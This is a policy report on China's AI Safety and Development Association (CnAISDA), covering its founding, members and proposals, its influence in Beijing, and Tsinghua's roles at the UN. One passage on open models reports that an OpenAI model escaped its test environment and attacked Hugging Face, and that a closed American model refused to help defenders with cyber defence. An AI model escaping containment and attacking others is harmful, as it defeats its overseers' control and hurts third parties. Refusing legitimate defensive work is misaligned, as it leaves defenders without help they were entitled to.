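China had no counterpart to send when the AI safety institutes met. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina reported several private theories for this: that Chinese ministries had moved too slowly, that the organisers wanted only friendly countries, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of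 founding an institute that nobody invited. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a newsletter written by someone who attended side events there, said the Chinese delegation saw the network as a way for Western countries to set testing rules without China.

Experts in China had been discussing an institute of their own for months. Singer and colleagues trace the first public signs to a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Its decision did not specify which risks or mention an institute, but anyone who wanted to found one could now cite an official text.

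Several groups then tried to become the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. Araujo and colleagues saw little government involvement in it and could not tell whether the projects on its website were the network's own or work its members would have done anyway. A group in Shanghai followed in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September. New websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

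That September Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. The name is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA used when it appeared five months later. DigiChina also found a website with the same Chinese name, first archived in September 2024, that listed no people or organisations. The basic plan therefore probably existed by the autumn. The months of silence that followed may have been due to disagreement over who would lead and belong to the network, which Singer and colleagues say Chinese experts were debating at the time.

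CnAISDA's list of members did not include Zeng's Beijing institute or the Shanghai group. However, the academy's Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, became a member, and CnAISDA's website lists him among its experts.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised it. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue chaired the event and said CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would speak for the Chinese side in talks with the other institutes.

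I-AIIG named eight leading participants, and four were Tsinghua professors: Xue, Yao, Tang and Shen. In the institute's summary, none of the four dwelt on catastrophe. Yao praised DeepSeek for making large models cheaper and spoke in general terms about risks and cooperation. Seven months earlier, in Shanghai, he had warned that humans could be "eliminated". Shen explained China's plans for AI legislation. Tang described five stages on the way to AGI, from models trained on large amounts of text to machines with consciousness. He put current systems between the second stage (alignment and reasoning) and the third (learning by themselves).

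The foreign speakers were blunter. Tegmark said powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards before release, as new drugs and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, argued that individual governments can deal with deepfakes themselves, but that preventing loss of control depends mainly on the few countries with the most advanced AI. He thought a worldwide network of safety institutes would be essential.

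The organisers' caution suited the summit, where many Chinese visitors felt that the main subject had moved from safety to innovation, according to Geopolitechs. The American vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China had created its counterpart to the American institute just as the American government was losing interest in that institute's original purpose. Its head had resigned shortly after Trump took office, and in June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

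### Eight members and a Tsinghua telephone number

CnAISDA had eight members at its launch:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
- CAICT, a state think tank whose full name is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
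- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which belongs to the industry ministry

Unlike the other institutions in CnAISDA, CCID has done little work on AI. It supports industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association, and does some work for the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration for CnAISDA, or may be there to represent people who want AI to develop quickly.

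Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and its website lists several Tsinghua people among its experts, including Yao, Xue and Xu Wei. At launch, the site did not list the experts' roles or a director. Fu is not on the list, although she did the most to publicise the new body. She announced it at a side event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

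Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own budget, staff or research team. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and many of the links did not work. Geopolitechs went further, calling CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and "not even a concrete organization".

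China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes also had no testing programme. Three of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT, test models, but they did so before they joined and each still does so on its own behalf. Between them, they check for answers that could harm China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals.

Singer and colleagues think a network appealed to the government because it did not have to choose among competing institutions. According to Geopolitechs, the network arose because Chinese researchers had no agreed leader on AI safety and the government had not decided what it wanted. The two explanations are compatible, since all the rivals could join a network while the government decided. The design was not unusual, as Canada, France and India had also built their counterparts from existing organisations.

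The government's exact role remains unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not say which ministry gave it. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has since publicly confirmed the support, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer and his co-authors from later in 2025.

### The founding proposal

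At the Paris event CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation:

1. Make the UN the main place for governments to discuss AI, with the safety institutes helping to compare risks and methods. Countries should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running.
2. Work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
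3. Build scientific agreement on risks and red lines, set early-warning thresholds for systems that could threaten humanity's existence, and spend more on safety research.
4. Share information among researchers, companies and governments, and develop standards together.
5. Create international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help developing countries to govern AI, including by giving them places to test systems.

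The third proposal closely resembles the Venice statement that Yao, Xue and Fu had signed five months earlier, which also combined red lines with early-warning thresholds. The proposal is the clearest sign that ideas from the scientists' meetings had reached a body that represents China abroad. France and India had announced their counterparts a month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. On that risk, CnAISDA's founders were closer to the original British idea than some newer institutes.

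The founders did not say who should carry out the proposals. The first would require someone to inspect advanced systems and someone with the power to shut them down. None of the big Chinese AI companies belonged to the network, so the only members likely to have such systems were the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy.

The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues print after the English, is a little weaker on the third proposal. In the English version, countries would set "early warning thresholds", which implies agreed levels of capability or risk. In Chinese, the founders ask for warnings about dangerous systems but don't mention thresholds. Without a threshold, a government could issue warnings whenever it liked and wouldn't have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

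### Why the name changes order

The association's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name lists development before safety and ends with the word for "network" (*wangluo*) rather than "association".

Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen the order to suit different audiences. Foreign institutes care about safety, so the founders may have wanted an English name that presented CnAISDA as one of those institutes. In China, the government's first concern is economic growth, and a body that seemed to put safety above development might have met opposition. The opening paragraph of the founding proposal differs in the same way, referring to "AI safety and governance" in English and to AI development and safety governance in Chinese.

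The Chinese order may simply follow the Communist Party's usual wording. The Party often speaks of balancing development and security, and DigiChina describes this balance as one of Xi's core messages. A Chinese reader would recognise the phrase and might not notice the order. If the Chinese name does follow this wording, the founders deliberately chose the order only in English.

Calling the body an "association" may have avoided confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had excluded China. The founders have not used the English name consistently. Fu called the body a "Network" in her article, and I-AIIG's report on the launch used both "Development and Safety" and "Safety and Development".

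### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

Fu ended her article by defending open-source models, which Chinese developers publish in large numbers. Bengio had warned that openly releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She considered them safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies.

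Part of the disagreement is about what outsiders can see. When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers anywhere can test the model and study its inner workings without asking permission. With a closed model, they depend on the access the company gives them. Fu's point is good but limited, because developers who publish the weights often don't publish the training data and methods.

A developer cannot take back an open model after someone finds a problem, so anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it even after a safer one appears. Transparency therefore helps most with faults that users want fixed, and much less with misuse, which Fu had admitted was the weak point of open models.

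Fu and Bengio could still agree about many existing models. Even on Bengio's view, openly releasing a model can do more good than harm if it is too weak to help cause a catastrophe. They would find it harder to agree on whether developers should stop publishing weights once a model passes some level of danger. CnAISDA's founding proposal suggests that they should, because it calls for countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with Fu's article, even though she was helping to promote the proposal.

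Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. That summer an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that the defenders used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after an American closed model refused to help with cyber defence. Fu could have cited this as an advantage of open models, because the defenders did not need a company's approval. An attacker would not need approval either, which is why Yao and Zhang had joined Bengio in London that April in proposing delays for the most dangerous open-weight models.

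The Chinese leadership's position is closer to Fu's, as Xi's call for open source in July 2026 showed. Open models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad, so Fu was also defending an important national interest.

### Meetings in Shanghai and Beijing

Singer and his co-authors had said that WAIC in July 2025 would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence. The association held several well-attended panels there, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed ways to verify safety claims and the dangers of many AI agents acting at once. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing about these subjects for the first time.

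CnAISDA also reissued safety commitments from Chinese AI companies. An industry alliance linked to CAICT had first published them in December 2024, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely resembled the Seoul commitments. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek, the company foreigners most wanted to see on the list, did not sign again. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

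In March 2026, experts from CnAISDA joined a meeting at I-AIIG with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues. I-AIIG (2026) reported that the visitors presented research on how to design an international agreement on extreme risks and check that countries comply with it. Xiao Qian told them that discussions of AI governance were moving from principles towards more formal cooperation.

CnAISDA's largest recent event was a private evening session on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, held during WAIC on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India and science officials from foreign embassies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). CnAISDA's four co-hosts included Tsinghua's technical, policy and security institutes (IIIS, I-AIIG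 and CISS), which rarely host events together.

Yao opened the session by outlining three groups of risks: misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also described a Tsinghua team's work on safety tests and ways to automate them. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a scheme for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role institutes like CnAISDA should have.

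This meeting was much more technical than the Paris launch. CnAISDA now says it will advance research on testing frontier models as well as represent China abroad. However, the research Yao and the others presented came from member institutions, and I-AIIG reported no agreement to test models jointly with a foreign institute. The list of members had not changed since Paris.

A month earlier, the American think tank Asia Society had concluded in *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026) that the network itself still did not test models, and warned that this could make official talks awkward. The American centre is a government agency whose staff work closely with AI companies, so the United States can send people whose job is testing models. CnAISDA would have to borrow such people from its members. The Asia Society hoped that talks with Washington would push China to assign testing to a few members and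 give them the authority to do it.

American restrictions are another obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying technology to it. They may still talk to its researchers, but AI Frontiers expected many to keep away because the limits are unclear. Britain and Singapore may be easier partners. Singer and colleagues note that the British institute has approached Chinese organisations before and that Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

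### Signs of influence at home

Representing China abroad does not necessarily bring influence over policy in Beijing, but Singer and colleagues see a hopeful sign in a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, two months after the Paris launch. It was only the second session on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leaders' thinking.

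The evidence for this is mostly timing. In July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, the Third Plenum had called for a system to supervise AI safety and had mentioned it alongside other public dangers such as pandemics. Warning and emergency systems are normal responses to such dangers, so the Politburo did not need experts on frontier AI to suggest them. But the experts who founded CnAISDA had been advising the government for years before then, and some of their advice may have reached the leadership earlier.

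Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026 is better evidence. As quoted by MIRI, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI "always under human control". The second phrase closely matches the ethical norms that Xue's committee published in 2021. An unnamed AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended, that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Many officials and scientists have used similar words, so the match does not prove that Xi got them from Xue. But China's most senior leader now clearly shared the expert committees' concern about losing control of AI.

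Other ministries interpret the word *anquan* differently. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a system to control AI risks to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chen's essay listed six kinds of risk, starting with political security. He feared that China's enemies would use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information.

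Chen's proposals also included better monitoring of risks, which makes the Politburo's summary harder to interpret. A system that monitors AI and warns of danger could look for models that deceive their developers or for fake videos of Chinese leaders. The official wording allows both, so it alone does not show that the Politburo shares Yao and Xue's fears.

SCSP argues that the main tension in Chinese policy is between control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to protect the Party's control over information and social order. The planning commission and the industry ministry want people and companies to adopt AI quickly. The adoption target for new smart devices and AI agents is more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A smaller group, including some academics, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and parts of the science ministry, worries about frontier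 risks, but it seems to have far less authority than the security and industry bodies.

This may help explain how CnAISDA won official support. The planning commission confirmed the government's backing, and the industry ministry runs CCID, one of CnAISDA's members. These are the two agencies that SCSP says favor speed. A body that speaks to foreigners about safety and places no limits on Chinese companies does little to hinder their aims. They might be less supportive if CnAISDA asked for the power to delay a model's release.

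Two attendees of the 2026 Shanghai conference came away with different impressions. Alvin Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" mostly means security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying more attention to it. Triolo thought China's safety institutes had matured a great deal in a year. In his account, Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to agree on standards with other countries.

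Both could be right, since Graylin and colleagues were partly describing different groups. The institutes can do more and better work each year while the companies change little. Graylin's contacts said that developers treat safety as following government rules, which are mainly about content. If so, the companies will probably take frontier risks seriously only when regulators make them.

So far there is little sign of that. According to AI Safety in China, one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In autumn 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have limited influence on policy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported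 in 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

Tsinghua has a more direct route into the foreign ministry. The Asia Society says the ministry depends heavily on outside experts for its work on AI, including Xue's institute, where Fu is honorary dean. This gives these experts a say in presenting China abroad, which is also CnAISDA's main purpose. But the foreign ministry cannot tell the planning, industry or security agencies what to do, so its reliance on these experts gives the university little power over domestic rules.

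In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and that the article did not call for slower development.

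A change in the law would be stronger evidence than another warning. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable tester in the network, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a private company's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would have good reason to object if the government gave it that power.

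## Tsinghua at the United Nations

CnAISDA's founders wanted the UN to be the main place where governments discuss AI, but nobody from Tsinghua has sat on either of the two AI expert bodies the UN has set up since 2023. However, Tsinghua's I-AIIG organises meetings alongside the UN's, often with UN agencies as partners, and Xue holds UN posts in related fields.

These roles carry different kinds of influence. Members of an expert body write findings that go to every government. The organiser of a side event chooses the topic and the speakers and may get to know useful ambassadors, but has no say in what the UN publishes.

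### Chinese members of the expert bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members from China were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had tried to found a Chinese AI safety institute, and Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law.

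Zeng has an unusually wide range of UN roles. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* describes him as a senior fellow of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and a member of expert groups on AI at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He also sits on a national committee on AI governance in China, apparently the one Xue chairs. If so, Zeng had the seat at the UN even though Xue was senior to him on that committee.

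The advisory body recommended an international panel of scientists, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, an article from IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development. The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a report every year.

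The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's AI panel, and Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In UN usage, capacity-building means helping countries, mostly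 poorer ones, acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack.

The two members from China are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he set up in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The university's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) describes his work on robotics, industrial AI and technical standards. The English text also seems to call him the university's president, which looks like a translation error. His institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the CnAISDA member that tests frontier models.

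Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese technology group's computing business, and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research laboratory in eastern China, since 2023. The UN's *Panel Members* mentions no post at Tsinghua or work on loss of control in either man's biography.

Tsinghua's absence is weak evidence that it lacks influence. No country has more than two members, so most leading Chinese researchers could not have been included. The two American members teach at the universities of Minnesota and Colorado, so MIT is absent too, despite its influence on American AI. It is also not publicly known whether Yao, Zhang or Xue wanted a seat.

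Bengio, who now co-chairs the panel, founded IDAIS with the Tsinghua scientists Yao and Zhang. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, announced the red lines call that Yao and Xue signed.

### Xue's posts at the UN

Xue has been a member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration since 2021. His current term runs from August 2025 to July 2029, according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*. The committee's 24 members meet once a year in New York and advise the UN's Economic and Social Council on how governments can run public services well.

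This work sometimes includes AI. In 2025 the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration urged governments to make the AI systems they use transparent and accountable, and encouraged national audit offices to develop common ways of checking them. It also wanted governments to assign clear responsibility for each AI project, so that people could seek a remedy when something went wrong. Such advice would help a person denied a pension because of a faulty program, but it has little to do with risks such as a model resisting shutdown.

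Guterres also appointed Xue to the ten-member leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, as the UN announced in August 2022 in *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. The forum's later list, *IGF Leadership Panel Members*, still includes him and names Ressa as vice-chair. Xue and Ressa had therefore served together well before she became co-chair of the scientific panel.

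A biography that CISS dates to 2020 lists Xue as a council member of the United Nations University and a co-chair of the leadership council of the UN's network on sustainable development. So he was already well known in UN circles, mainly as an expert on public policy and development, before the current concern about frontier AI.

| UN body | Chinese members | Tsinghua member |
|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–24 | Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan | None |
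| UN scientific panel, 2026–29 | Song Haitao, Wang Jian | None |
| Committee of Experts on Public Administration | Xue Lan, since 2021 | Xue Lan |
| Internet Governance Forum leadership panel | Xue Lan, from 2022 | Xue Lan |

### A forum with UN partners

I-AIIG held its first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 18 December 2020. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) was the forum's "international supporting organization", and its head in China, Beate Trankmann, gave one of the welcoming speeches. Tsinghua University did not explain what else the support involved.

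The main speakers included the UN's special adviser on digital cooperation, Fabrizio Hochschild, and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, as well as officials from three Chinese ministries. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu also spoke, as did Max Tegmark, who later encouraged Chinese experts to found a safety institute. The event took place almost three years before the first IDAIS meeting.

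However, the forum was mostly about other dangers. The organisers were thinking about the Covid pandemic, when governments had used AI for diagnosis, contact tracing and facial recognition, and about whether AI would widen existing inequalities. Many UN agencies regularly deal with such problems, which made them natural partners.

UNDP has also supported one of I-AIIG's youth contests. Hochschild visited the institute again in March 2026, after he had left the UN.

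### The United Nations University on campus

The United Nations University (UNU) does research and teaching for the UN. In April 2026 it announced a hub on the Tsinghua campus for ethical and responsible AI, with I-AIIG as host. Liang Zheng of I-AIIG and Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau coordinate the work, according to United Nations University (2026).

The hub's researchers plan joint studies of AI risks, ethical evaluation and global rules. The partners also want to start a dual master's degree, offer internships at UNU and train policymakers, especially those from developing countries. Tsinghua students could then go on to work in international organisations, which may over time give the university more influence than any single conference.

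Besides its hub at Tsinghua, UNU has one on AI and finance in Shanghai and one on humanitarian technology at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. UNU is an academic body, so hosting a hub does not give I-AIIG a part in negotiations between governments.

The hub co-organised I-AIIG's forum in Shanghai that July. I-AIIG also listed it among the partners of its main event in Geneva, although the hub was not an outside supporter. According to I-AIIG, UNU's policy research centre in New York provided the venue for a session on AI governance in September, during the UN General Assembly.

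### Xue's statement before the Global Dialogue

The UN's other new AI body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. It is a forum for all 193 member states to discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners, using evidence from the scientific panel, and it does not negotiate treaties.

In March 2026 Xue spoke at one of the consultations that helped set the agenda. He said that rules must prevent harm while leaving room for innovation and for uses of AI that help poorer countries. In his view, managing risk and promoting development are "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda". He wanted national rules to be interoperable, so that countries with different laws could work together, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026).

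The consultations lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Xue's statement avoided choosing between the two priorities.

### Geneva, July 2026

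The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The scientific panel presented its first report there. The panel found that AI was improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

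On the first day, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event titled "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI: Bridging Global Evidence and Local Realities through Scientific Collaboration". Nearly 200 people attended. The partners included Kenya's technology envoy, two AI safety groups, the UN Foundation and the Minderoo Foundation, which has also funded the CISS talks with Brookings.

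The speakers came from several networks around Tsinghua. Ressa and Song Haitao were members of the scientific panel, Russell was on I-AIIG's academic committee, and Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, had served with Zeng on the earlier advisory body. Shen Jian, a Chinese ambassador in Geneva, also spoke. A few weeks earlier, Xiao Qian had presented the US–China Track II dialogue at a UNIDIR conference there, and CISS reported that its delegation had met Shen during the visit.

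Xue made three proposals, according to I-AIIG (2026):

- Scientists should protect the principles of the international scientific community, such as openness and mutual trust.
- Countries should create "safe zones" where researchers can collaborate on subjects that benefit everyone, including AI safety.
- Governments and others should spend more on research partnerships, exchanges and shared knowledge, particularly for developing countries.

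He also said that excluding researchers because of their nationality went against the values of science, and asked national AI safety institutes to work together more closely. Russell wanted AI developers to stay within a "safe envelope", with internationally agreed limits on how systems may behave. Song thought scientists needed better access to frontier systems and computing power, which they could get by working with companies.

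### What a safe zone would need

Xue's second proposal is the most interesting because it addresses real obstacles, such as the travel worries Xiao described and the American Entity List. A government could ease those worries by announcing that it would not penalise researchers for working on certain safety topics, and it could make limited exceptions to its technology restrictions.

I-AIIG's account does not list topics for a safe zone, however, or explain who would run one. Choosing the topics would be hard, because scientists who study how to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack need to know what the attack involves, and better ways to control a model can also make it more useful to a company or an army. American officials might suspect that China wanted the zone mainly as a way around export controls, and Chinese officials might worry about handing over details of Chinese models.

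A narrow version seems more realistic. The two countries could begin with tests that both already publish, or with ways to report accidents, before moving on to research that requires access to unreleased models. Xue's wording would allow this. But his first proposal, for openness across the scientific community, goes much further, and governments that accept a small safe zone may do so because they want to keep restrictions everywhere else.

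### The closed roundtable

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, I-AIIG held a private roundtable on frontier AI with the International AI Governance Association. More than 40 people from governments, international organisations, universities and companies took part. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Tsinghua vice president Wang Hongwei opened the event and Xue moderated it.

The first panel discussed how well current tests of frontier models work, what engineers can do to make models safer, and how to give companies a reason to act responsibly. The panelists included Russell, Gong Ke, a former head of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, and Daniele Gerundino, a former senior official of the International Organization for Standardization. Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect and Li Boxun, the chief technology officer of the Chinese company Infinigence AI, were also on the panel.

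Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing moderated the second panel, which covered developing countries, cultural differences and "sovereign AI", a country's wish to control the AI it depends on. Although the event had "frontier AI" in its title, half the programme was about including more countries in governance.

I-AIIG named the panellists but attributed particular opinions only to the opening and closing speakers. John Higgins, who chairs the association, ended by asking for different rules for companies that develop AI and those that only use it. I-AIIG reported no agreement or joint text. None of the named panellists came from a leading frontier AI company, so most of the people discussing the tests would not have to run them before a release.

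Two days later, I-AIIG held another event in Geneva, on how countries could apply new UN rules for driverless vehicles, according to I-AIIG (2026). The institute used the word "safety" that week for both extreme risks from frontier models and the behaviour of cars.

### The forum in Shanghai

I-AIIG repeated the combination on a larger scale at WAIC on 18 July. Its forum there drew more than 300 people and, by the institute's count, over 150,000 online views. UNDP, UNICEF, UNESCO and UNU supported the forum, mostly through their offices in the region. UNDP's global head, Alexander De Croo, gave the keynote. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) summarises his argument that people should judge AI by whether it improves healthcare, education and farming, rather than by technical breakthroughs alone.

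Xue presented a draft World AI Capacity Index covering 92 countries. He and his colleagues define AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The index combines measures of development, such as how widely technology spreads, with measures of governance, such as the strength of regulators. The researchers found that AI development was ahead of governance in many countries.

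A government can use a combined index to see whether it is buying AI faster than it is learning to regulate it. The definition, however, is about creating value. Depending on how the researchers weight the parts, a country might earn a high overall score through rapid adoption while doing little to prepare for a serious accident, so readers would need to look at the governance scores separately.

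The forum also included a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, presented it as a way to assess what an agent can do, classify the threats and choose a response. This framework is closer to the concerns of the IDAIS scientists, but the most detailed discussion of frontier risks took place in CnAISDA's private session that evening.

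### The case for joining safety to development

The political argument for Xue's approach is that many governments would have little reason to take part if the UN offered them only warnings and restrictions. Most UN members do not build frontier AI, and many worry more about being left without the technology than about losing control of it. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, Uruguay spoke for a large bloc of developing countries and asked for their fair inclusion in AI governance.

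Some kinds of safety also require capacity. A government needs engineers to protect its hospitals from an AI-enabled attack, and officials who can tell whether a company's test results are meaningful. The members of the scientific panel wrote that the gap between countries comes from unequal access to AI and from unequal power to influence how it develops. They counted skills, infrastructure and the ability to govern as part of that power.

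This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Criminals can use an open-weight model against any country, so better defences in Kenya or Brazil reduce the harm directly. Capacity-building helps least with loss of control, which Xue considers the most worrying risk. Xue told the *People's Daily* that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models, according to Pekingnology's translation. Training officials elsewhere would not prevent a Chinese or American company from losing control of a system.

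### The worry about extreme risks

People who care mainly about catastrophic risks have reason to fear that development will crowd those risks out of the discussion. After the Geneva session, its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas where views were converging. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list did not include loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

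The subject had come up in Geneva. UN News' preview, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), centred on the possibility of catastrophe. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four official themes, and Guterres named safety and red lines as his first two priorities, ahead of capacity, according to IISD. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the scientific panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

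But "safety" and "red lines" have broad meanings at the UN. According to the UN's text of his speech, Guterres's proposals on safety included a pledge to protect children from harmful AI, and he began his remarks on red lines with human rights. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, drew their red lines around self-copying systems and weapons of mass destruction. Before the next Dialogue, the scientific panel plans shorter papers on the environment, child safety and how well different rules work, none of which is specifically about extreme risks.

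The size of the forum adds to the difficulty, because 163 delegations can most easily agree on uncontroversial points. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, described the Dialogue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as constrained by its scale, but welcomed the attention to problems that civil society had long raised.

China's interests also favour the development half. In 2024, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has pointed out, China won the Assembly's support for a resolution on AI capacity-building. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with 29 countries signing the founding agreement. Xue said in the same *People's Daily* interview that WAICO would turn the UN's ideas into action and would not replace the UN. He also acknowledged that Chinese companies could find new business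 by helping other countries adopt AI. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments.

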